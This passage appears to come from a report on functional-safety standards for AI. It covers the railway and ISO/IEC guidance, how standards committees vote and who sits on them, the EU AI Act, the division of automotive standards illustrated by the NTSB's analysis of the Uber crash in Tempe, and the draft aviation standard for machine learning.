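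The distinction between tools and running functions is reasonable because reviewers can read code that a language model has written, trace it to the requirements and measure how much of it the tests exercise, but they cannot do this with a trained network. AI tools still have problems. The supplier of a cloud-based tool may change the underlying model at any time, so the committee advises developers to record versions and consider keeping local copies. Its guidance also covers the independence of the people who write the software from those who check it. That independence could become a formality if a developer and a tester both relied on the same model, since the same misreading of a requirement might then appear in both the code and the tests.

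The draft is much more cautious about trained software that runs on the railway. If the function has a SIL, engineers must develop the program that defines the model, and the algorithm that trains it, according to the ordinary rules. The committee then describes four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving:

- The training data must be complete enough that situations missing from them are sufficiently unlikely to occur.
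- Verifiers cannot tell how much of the trained software their tests have covered, and they cannot make up for this by analysing its structure.
- Validators have to establish that the software has learned the right function, although people use machine learning precisely because it generalizes beyond the cases they defined.
- Small deviations in the input can mislead the software, which has not learned what causes what.

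CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and iTeh Standards lists April 2027 as the publication date.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

Both the railway committee and the committee responsible for IEC 61508 are looking to the specialists in AI standards. The specialists' main contribution so far is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited by its number, TR 5469. Egawa and Mariani presented a draft of it in 2022, and India adopted the finished version. It covers three uses of AI. Engineers may put AI inside a safety function, for example by having a neural network decide when to stop a robot. They may use conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls. Or they may use AI to help design and develop a safety function.

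The drafters also suggest classifying each application by its usage level, which describes how closely the AI is involved with safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions (for example, diagnostics) |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
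| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The other half of the scheme is the technology class. AI is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards are insufficient but additional methods can fill the gap, and in Class III if no known methods can. One product may contain components from several classes. The code libraries beneath a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple formula with hand-set parameters can be entirely Class I.

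The drafters' advice depends on both class and usage level. Engineers can apply the existing standards to Class I at any usage level. For Class II at levels A1 to C, they need extra requirements suited to the application. For Class III at those levels, the drafters knew of no adequate methods when they published the report. At level D the class doesn't matter, and the AI may keep learning while in use, which the table rules out at every other level.

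Much therefore depends on whether an application counts as level C or D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. A separate, conventional system handles emergency shutdown, so the designers chose level D. The shutdown system will work whatever the AI predicts, but the AI could still change how often the plant needs it. Operators may prevent an emergency by acting on a good prediction, or let one develop because a bad prediction reassured them. TR 5469 gives a change in how often a safety system is needed as its example of level C. It also mentions both C and D as possible levels for a system that helps a human supervisor, so the designers' choice is defensible. If an assessor insisted on C, however, the designers would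 have to show that their model was not Class III.

Steimers and Bömer raised two objections when the report was still a draft. First, the usage levels do not reflect how dangerous the whole system is, so an AI function in a small machine can get the same level as one in a chemical plant. Second, the classes depend entirely on whether AI complies with functional-safety standards, although the drafters were writing the report because those standards did not deal with AI. In their KAN article, they suggested that a later chapter of the report about characteristics of AI, such as complexity, could be a better basis for the classes.

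Their second objection is more serious because the committees now depend on one another. The railway committee is waiting for mature standards on AI, while the AI specialists define their easiest class by what the functional-safety standards can already handle. Class II could end this mutual dependence, but only if someone specifies the additional methods and other engineers accept them.

### Ladkin's objection from flight control

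In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at a German engineering consultancy, argues that TR 5469 also misdescribes some of the systems it is supposed to cover. He objects to a passage that divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge about the application, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Engineers can treat the algorithm much like an ordinary software library. Ladkin compares this kind of model to an oracle that answers questions.

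His counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its control system. One aim was to let the pilot keep using the normal controls after the aircraft lost some control surfaces, for example through battle damage. In Ladkin's account of such systems, sensors measure the aircraft and its surroundings, and a model combines the measurements. An adaptive controller uses the result to command the control surfaces and engines. The sensors then measure how the aircraft moves, and the cycle repeats.

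The division into model and algorithm does not fit this arrangement. The controller is the only part that could count as the algorithm, but it contains the learned component and embodies the purpose of the whole system. It also issues commands instead of predictions, and a wrong command can cause an accident, so engineers cannot treat it like a software library. Ladkin concludes that the report will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

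Ladkin's quotations differ from the published text, however, and appear to come from an earlier draft. He consulted his online sources in August 2023, and the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), went to a vote that October. The published version divides an AI system into a model and its parameters. The parameters hold what the system has learned, and the model uses them to calculate an output. This describes a neural network in a flight controller fairly well, since engineers programmed the network's structure and training produced its weights. The published version drops the claim that the algorithm plays no part in functional safety, and states that safety depends on both the model and the parameters. Much of Ladkin's argument about the division therefore no longer applies.

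There are still other reasons to take his conclusion seriously. The published report includes a three-stage diagram in which a system acquires data, learns from them and produces an output. The drafters acknowledge in a note that the diagram omits the feedback loops of systems that change the situation they are responding to. Flight control has such a loop, because each command alters what the sensors measure next. The drafters are also unclear about whether controllers may continue to learn in flight. Their classification table allows only learning during development at levels A1 to C, but elsewhere they suggest considering systems that keep learning in operation "very carefully" before using them at those levels.

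### When guidance becomes a requirement

Ladkin thinks TR 5469 matters even though it is purely informative and nobody has to follow it. He says that courts and other organizations treat IEC documents as evidence of how the profession thinks engineers should work, and pay little attention to whether a passage is normative or informative. He cites no court cases, so it is hard to tell how often this has happened. It is plausible, though, because a court dealing with an accident needs some benchmark, and engineers have published few others for AI in safety functions. A manufacturer might have to explain why it departed from a classification table that the drafters offered only as an example. People have already read the AI row in IEC 61508 as having more force than it does.

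According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed TR 5469. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN, the German standards body, says in its description of Part 1 that engineers should use it with the applicable functional-safety standards, so it will supplement IEC 61508 rather than replace it. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The series was still in draft when the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

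To write requirements, the group will have to settle questions that the report could leave open. Developers of a controller that learns in flight will need to know whether they may use it in a safety function, and assessors will need a rule for when an operator's aid belongs at level C.

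## How standards committees are composed and reach agreement

TR 5469 needed only a simple majority of the countries voting to be published, because it is a technical report and contains only guidance. TS 22440, which will contain requirements, needs a two-thirds majority. A committee's decisions also depend on who can afford to take part, who writes the first draft and who decides that the members agree.

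### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC give each country one vote, which its national standards body casts. In a committee, the voting members are the countries that have undertaken to take an active part, while observers may comment and attend meetings. ISO (2026) announced that a single rulebook for both organizations would come into force on 5 October 2026. In that rulebook, *Directives, Part 1*, ISO/IEC (2026) lay down five main steps for a full International Standard:

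1. A national body, or another party with the right to do so, proposes the project. Two-thirds of the committee's members who vote must approve it, and in all but the smallest committees at least five countries must promise to send experts.
2. A working group writes a draft. Countries nominate most of the experts in the group, but the experts act in a personal capacity and do not speak for their country.
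3. The committee's members have at least eight weeks to comment. The working group revises the draft until the committee's chair judges that the members have reached consensus.
4. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote on the revised draft.
5. They vote again on the final text within six weeks, and nobody may change its technical content after that. The committee can skip this vote if the previous draft passed and needed no technical changes.

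Committees can also publish lower-status documents by a shorter route. The last column of the table applies the thresholds to a committee with 37 voting members, the number the ISO/IEC committee on AI had in October 2023 (Diab, 2023, *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*). It assumes that all 37 vote and nobody else does.

| Document | Votes needed | May contain requirements | Votes against that would block it |
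|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of voting members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Yes | 10 |
| Technical specification (TS) | Two-thirds in favour | Yes | 13 |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Simple majority | Yes | 19 |
| Technical report (TR) | Simple majority | No | 19 |

The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without reasons. If a committee cannot settle the technical issues in a full standard in time, it may instead publish the text as a technical specification, which has a lower status, and leave the disagreement unresolved. ISO/PAS 8800, the carmakers' document on AI, is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs the least support of any type of document that can contain requirements.

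Most of the argument takes place before these votes, when the chair judges whether there is consensus. Under the ISO/IEC definition, consensus need not be unanimous, but no important group with a stake in the matter can remain opposed on a point of substance. The committee's leaders decide which groups have a stake and whether an objector represents an important part of them. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but the objector has no veto. An objector who loses can appeal.

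### Who counts as a voter

Other standards bodies give the vote to different people. At SAE International, which writes standards for cars and aircraft, committee members take part as individual experts and are not supposed to represent their employers. EUROCAE's members are organizations, mainly manufacturers, air navigation providers and authorities, which send staff to its working groups. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists two chairs for the AI group, from Airbus and Thales, and a secretary from Collins Aerospace. The group is drafting ED-324, a process standard for aircraft products that use AI.

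UL, the American body that publishes the UL 4600 standard for driverless vehicles, sorts committee members into interest categories such as producers, users, consumers and government. Under the American rules for safety standards, no category may make up more than a third of the voters.

Each system has a weakness. Engineers who vote as individuals may still favour the employers who pay them. Organizational membership favours companies that can spare staff for years of meetings. UL's limit on each category addresses imbalance most directly, but it works only if members are classified correctly, which is hard for consultants with undisclosed clients. Under national voting, a multinational company has no vote of its own, but it can join the national body of every country where it has an office and argue for the same position in each.

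In *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), ISO's technical management board accepts that working-group experts have interests to protect and will bring them to the group, and it does not regard this as improper. Experts do not have to declare their interest in the subject separately if it is already known and is their only one. Chairs and convenors must put the international interest first.

### The joint group on AI and functional safety

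Two committees, SC 42 and SC 65A, had a claim to decide how engineers may use AI in safety functions. SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, first met in 2018 and has the task of guiding other committees that develop AI applications. SC 65A is the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. The two committees now share a working group, which is drafting TS 22440.

According to the history published by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the committee approved the project for TR 5469 in April 2020, gave it to one of its own working groups, and invited SC 65A to comment the following year. Egawa and Mariani describe a closer connection, in which the drafters worked in liaison with a task force from the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508. In April 2023, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a new document containing requirements and approved a joint group with SC 65A to write it, so the functional-safety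 engineers who had advised on the guidance in TR 5469 became co-authors of the requirements.

The group had held its first meeting by October 2023. SC 42 administers it as JWG 4, while DIN's *IEC/SC 65A/JWG 21* page lists it under its IEC name. Riccardo Mariani, nominated by Italy, was its convenor in November 2024. BSI describes SC 42 as representing the AI community and SC 65A as the specialist in functional safety. Each committee needs the other's expertise because few people have both trained a neural network and had to satisfy a safety assessor.

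Administering a joint group gives a committee some power. When ISO's management board reviewed joint groups between ISO committees in June 2026, it found that only the administering committee's members had decided whether to approve a full standard. It decided to count the members of all participating committees together, with one vote per country. This decision leaves open whether the same rule applies to TS 22440, which is a technical specification, or to SC 65A, which belongs to the IEC. It is therefore unclear whether the votes of countries that belong to SC 65A but not to SC 42 will count.

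SC 65A has power of its own because it controls IEC 61508 and other standards that engineers will use together with TS 22440. A country with one vote also has to reconcile the views of its AI specialists and safety engineers before voting. In Germany, DIN has made the functional-safety committee responsible for the German version of Part 1, so safety engineers there will have a large say over a document that the AI committee administers internationally.

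The work is slow. ISO/IEC planned to publish TR 5469 by June 2023 but published it in January 2024, almost four years after SC 42 approved the project. Under the current rules, a project is cancelled automatically if it has not reached its approval vote within 36 months. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of TS 22440 on 6 May 2024, so it would have until May 2027 to reach that vote.

### How a committee's text acquires legal force

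Companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard, but the European Union gives some standards a stronger role. Since 1985, much EU product legislation has contained only essential requirements and left the technical details to "harmonised" standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards bodies.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, education or recruitment, and leaves the details to standards. Under Article 9, for example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure or test for this. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working out such details in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021.

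The European Commission described the next steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. After a public consultation and a vote by the national bodies, the Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume these companies meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method satisfies the law.

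Most companies will probably follow the standards, so JTC 21 will in practice decide much of what the Act requires. For most high-risk systems, the Act also lets the company carry out the conformity assessment itself. A developer could therefore apply the committee's standards and put a system on the market without an outside assessor examining it.

The Commission keeps some control. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after it is cited. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements and the committee followed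 the proper procedure. It is hard to separate legal requirements from technical content when the technical content includes deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. It replied to the Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any standard under the AI Act, that it was worried about the delay, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most high-risk obligations would apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws would apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the standards were not ready.

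### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one in *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others had described as members, and checked other online material such as conference profiles. It found 143 people.

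| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had one representative. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

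The count probably omits at least a quarter of the committee's experts, since the Commission told the researchers that more than 200 were involved. Consultants are also probably more likely than civil servants to mention JTC 21 online, because advertising a seat on the committee can win them clients. The researchers, however, saw no reason to expect such differences between kinds of members.

However, the Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cites a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. Only people with access to CEN and CENELEC's online platform can read the results, so outsiders cannot check how many members answered or how they described themselves.

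The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' list had called themselves independent, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%, and non-industry members would be a clear majority. The disagreement may be largely about whom consultants represent. They do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, and in meetings people hear only a participant's name and country.

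Better evidence comes from the few national bodies that publish the membership of their AI committees, since it does not depend on LinkedIn. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. More than half of the British committee's 89 members also came from industry, and only two came from civil society. In France, industry had more than half of the seats, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. These committees decide how their countries vote in JTC 21. A 2004 study of ISO found a similar pattern, with industry and consultants together making up half of the participants and non-governmental organizations 3%.

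The number of people on a committee is a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and no more than five wrote the standards. Another expert described people from seven countries supporting the same view in a meeting, all of whom turned out to have the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously, so nobody can check their accounts, but a former representative of the European consumer organization BEUC also recalled experts from one company defending each other's comments on behalf of different countries.

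When the campaigners presented their findings, the Commission acknowledged that industry was in the majority. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and added that civil society was better represented than in the work on other safety laws. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that companies have the necessary expertise and will be the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who worked for a provider of AI systems.

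The argument from expertise is strong for questions such as how to test a model's accuracy, but weaker for those such as how much bias to tolerate in a system that screens job applicants, because the people affected have knowledge and interests that the developer lacks.

### The cost of taking part and of reading the result

EU law gives four organizations the right to take part in European standard-setting on behalf of small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They have no vote, but the EU pays part of their costs. Average annual grants range from €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation, ETUC, to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and cover all their work on standards, including AI.

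They have gained some influence this way. Small Business Standards convenes the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. But these organizations told a Commission evaluation that long projects, high costs and a lack of specialist skills still hold them back. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, also consider the low involvement of civil society difficult to overcome, and argue that academics should take part much more.

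Other outsiders have less support. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and some national bodies charge high membership fees. One participant from a non-profit organization waited nine months for access to the documents. Joining international committees as well would roughly double the cost, and the four EU-funded organizations have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC committees. This matters because more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones.

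Most standards are also expensive to read. An Irish online shop charges €192 before tax for TR 5469, a 73-page guidance document (ISO/IEC, 2024). A manufacturer can easily afford that, but the cost adds up for a student or a small charity that wants to compare a dozen standards.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only to standards it has already cited in the Official Journal. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public consultation, but the minutes and working papers are not public. Even ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the task group started to inform outsiders, refers readers to their national bodies for details because all current projects are confidential.

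After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman examined how the Commission oversees this process. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026, summarized in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). It concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and meaningfully reviews their standards, but encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency. This answers the charge that the Commission exercises no control, but does not give outsiders a way to see which objections a committee heard and rejected.

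### What consensus removes and what it misses

Consensus is a good way to catch one person's mistake. Committees must respond to every comment, and a national body that votes against a draft must give technical reasons. If two voting members disagree with the chair's decision to move a draft forward, the committee must discuss it at a meeting. TR 5469 seems to have benefited from such scrutiny, since the drafters dropped some wording that Ladkin criticized. The public record does not show who objected to it.

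Mistakes that committee members share are much harder to catch. Members who have the same training or work for the same few companies can overlook the same problem, much as separate teams of programmers make similar errors.

For example, SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, using ISO's usual concept of risk, which concerns risk to the organization and allows a company to weigh harm against opportunity and profit. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged this. When large technology companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt the standard for the AI Act, its members objected that the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission agreed and ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management.

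SC 42's members had agreed on ISO's concept of "risk", which was reasonable for a company managing its own affairs but could have weakened protection for the public if JTC 21 had copied it. A committee with different members and a different purpose noticed the problem. The dispute delayed the start of work on the European quality-management standard by more than a year, but the extra time allowed a substantial correction. Some participants suspected, without offering proof, that companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to keep the work at the international level.

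The need for agreement can also weaken a text. The same expert said that industry lobbying often limited ISO/IEC documents to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. This is one person's account, but the voting rules make it plausible. A quarter of the votes can block a full standard, and replacing "shall" with "should" is an easy way to win over some opponents.

Under these rules, if the committee's leaders decide that a lone objector does not represent an important part of the interests concerned, they record the objection in the minutes and continue. The public usually cannot read those minutes, and the published standard need not mention the objection. The committee does not consider comments on a final draft until the next review of the standard. An engineer who relies on the standard may therefore never learn that a specialist considered one of its methods unsafe.

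The objectors in JTC 21 had the support of a law that defined risk differently, and of Commission officials who attended the meetings and could refuse to cite the resulting standard. Specialists who object to a clause in TS 22440 will have to persuade their colleagues without that support, unless the EU or another legislator makes the specification part of its law.

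## How separate standards divide one system's risks

A standards committee has to decide which hazards its document covers before it can vote on any requirement, and it records that decision in the scope clause at the front of the standard. Engineers who claim conformity must deal with the causes of harm inside the scope and can leave the rest to others. When the text is unclear, they look to the committee's members to interpret it.

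Dividing the work this way makes sense when different causes of accidents call for different expertise. People who can calculate how often a sensor chip fails seldom know how to keep out a hacker. But a single accident can have causes covered by different standards, as well as causes that no standard covers.

### Four documents for one car

Suppose a car's automatic braking system fails to brake for a pedestrian. Four ISO documents might apply, depending on why it failed.

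| Document | Causes of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (first edition 2011) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A broken connection cuts off the camera |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A function that works as designed but is not good enough, and foreseeable misuse | Low sun dazzles a healthy camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors in AI elements | The training images included hardly anyone in a wheelchair |
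| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cyberattacks | An intruder sends false messages to the brakes |

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It fills a gap in ISO 26262, which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the designers intended. A camera that cannot see when facing a low sun has not malfunctioned if its data sheet lists that limitation. A carmaker could therefore satisfy ISO 26262 and still sell a car that hits people because its camera cannot see them in those conditions.

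ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) overlaps with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under it, developers adapt ISO 26262 to deal with an AI system's malfunctions and extend ISO 21448 to deal with its insufficiencies. The drafters thought AI was too varied and changing too quickly for detailed requirements that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so they concentrated on principles for building a separate safety argument for each project.

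The document also leaves out hazard and risk analysis, which remains with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. The AI specialists start from safety requirements that other people wrote. If those people overlooked a hazard, the AI team can meet every requirement in the document and have no reason to look for that hazard.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) found that the car industry's standards covered data and the system's whole life cycle less fully than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800 came out a month later with a chapter on each.

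One ISO subcommittee is responsible for all four documents. The same working group developed ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, while the AI and security documents each have their own group, and SAE International co-authored the security standard. The four documents therefore divide work within one organization, whereas separate AI and functional-safety committees share TS 22440.

### Which cars count as AI-based

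A manufacturer also has to decide whether its car contains AI at all. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) compares definitions of the term. Its lead authors work at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and most of the others work at companies such as Mercedes-Benz and MAN. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Nolte, Salem and colleagues object that any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules does the same. The definition in the general ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI is just as broad.

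ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model more narrowly, as one that reaches its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This covers trained networks and some older expert systems, but not programs that only follow rules people wrote. Nolte and colleagues adopt this definition because it identifies a real difference. Under it, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to an automated car that runs entirely on written rules, and ISO/PAS 8800 also applies if the car has trained perception.

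The paper recommends that manufacturers work out what the broader AI standards can contribute at each stage of development, and have a convincing argument for leaving any out. It does not give a fixed list of standards for every car. Its main proposal is that engineers first analyse hazards in terms of how the vehicle behaves, without asking what might cause the behaviour, and only then sort the causes by standard.

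In one hypothetical example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is driving past too fast to stop. Engineers applying ISO 21448 might trace this to a specification that omitted hidden areas where someone could be standing, and then require the car to respond to hidden pedestrians. If the component is trained, its training data would also have to contain labelled examples of hidden areas. Other engineers, applying ISO 26262, could start from the same hazardous behaviour and look for a brake fault.

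Nolte and colleagues also argue that people blame AI for difficulties that come from the open road, where designers cannot foresee every situation whatever technology they use. This seems right, and it is a reason not to leave such situations to the AI specialists. The proposal is weakest at its last step, linking the safety of the vehicle to the performance of the trained component. ISO/PAS 8800 requires this link but gives no specific method for making it, and Nolte and colleagues accept that finding one needs more research.

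### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, while an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the system's log.

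The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane while she walked across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

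The system recognized an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and it gave the operator no warning. By then, braking within the system's limits could not prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

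The system could have stopped in time if it had correctly identified the pedestrian ahead. Uber allowed it to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up over 1.4 seconds. From just under 45 mph, it would have stopped in about 42 metres, which it would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. For roughly three and a half seconds after first detecting her, the system could still have stopped short of her within those limits.

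The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The table divides these causes, and the technical weaknesses behind them, among the four ISO documents. The division is retrospective because only ISO 26262 had been published at the time.

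| Cause | Document that would cover it |
|---|---|
| Software not designed for people crossing away from a crosswalk | ISO 21448 |
| Loss of earlier positions whenever the label changed | ISO 21448 |
| Unstable labels | ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 if a trained model produced them |
| One-second delay and no hard braking to reduce the harm | ISO 21448 |
| Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off | ISO 21448 for the lost protection; ISO 26262 for the technical conflict behind it |
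| Operator distracted by her phone | ISO 21448, arguably |
| One operator instead of two, and rare checks on operators | None |
| Inadequate safety culture | ISO 26262, in part |
| Impaired pedestrian crossing in front of the car | ISO 21448, as a situation to expect |
| No state review of the test programme | None |

The NTSB's findings do not involve an attack, which ISO/SAE 21434 would cover, and the log contained no sensor or system failures, the central subject of ISO 26262. The car behaved as its designers had programmed it to, and ISO 21448 addresses hazards of that kind. ISO published a preliminary version of that standard in January 2019, ten months after the woman's death.

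Switching off Volvo's safety systems shows how work within one scope can create a hazard in another. Volvo and Uber regarded their systems as incompatible because both sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Conflicting brake commands fall under ISO 26262, and disabling one system removed the conflict, so an engineer responsible only for malfunctions might have considered it solved. But disabling Volvo's system also removed a safeguard. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, the companies' engineers changed the radar frequency and set priorities for the brakes so that both systems could run together.

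The operator's distraction is harder to classify. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Uber prohibited phones at the wheel, which suggests the distraction should be excluded. However, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking that rule in less than a year, so it could foresee the problem.

None of the four documents covers how a company should supervise its test drivers. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. A camera filmed each operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. ISO 26262 requires a safety culture, but only for engineering the product. Strictly, neither it nor ISO 21448 applied to a prototype, because ISO wrote both for vehicles in series production.

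The main thing missing in Tempe was someone with the power and duty to require companies to follow safety guidance. SAE International had issued J3018, on testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads, in 2015, but it was voluntary. The federal regulator's safety self-assessments were also voluntary, and Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. The NTSB recommended making the self-assessments compulsory and having experts in Arizona examine each application before testing began.

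Uber's instructors trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. The software's designers nonetheless did not account for them. This is good evidence for the shared analysis that Nolte and colleagues propose, because an operator and a software engineer who went through the car's behaviour together would probably have noticed the omission.

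### Aviation's draft standard for machine learning

Aviation's standards bodies have excluded more from the start. EUROCAE's AI group and its counterpart at SAE International are jointly writing a standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. Its number is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA, gives the limits of the first issue:

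- The model must learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and must not go on learning in service.
- Developers may use the standard only up to DAL C, the grade for failures with major consequences. If their hazard assessment calls for DAL A or B, the standard is not available to them.
- Information security and human factors are outside the scope.

Even so, the work has taken a long time. The joint committee formed in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assessed whether existing aviation standards were compatible with machine learning and what a new one would need. The first SAE ballot on the new standard closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE started its consultation that August, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

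It missed that date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, lists ED-324 among the standards still under development. EUROCAE's page for the AI group lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Examples to show developers how to apply the standard are due six months later.

The committee's slides describe the limits as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for DAL A or B. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which want to certify such systems, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the disagreement.

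The time needed for testing is another reason to stop at DAL C, although the committee does not use this argument. Testers running 1,000 copies could demonstrate the DAL C failure rate in 12 days, but would need more than three years for DAL B. Developers of a trained model cannot avoid such tests by arguing that it probably has no faults, so DAL C is about the highest grade they can support with measurements.

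The FAA, by contrast, worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the model installed in the aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the inputs it will receive.

The FAA has already agreed on such evidence for one product without waiting for the standard. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA accepted a method for showing that it complied with existing rules. Collins had chosen an undemanding case. The network is at DAL D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

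### EASA's rules in 2025 and 2026

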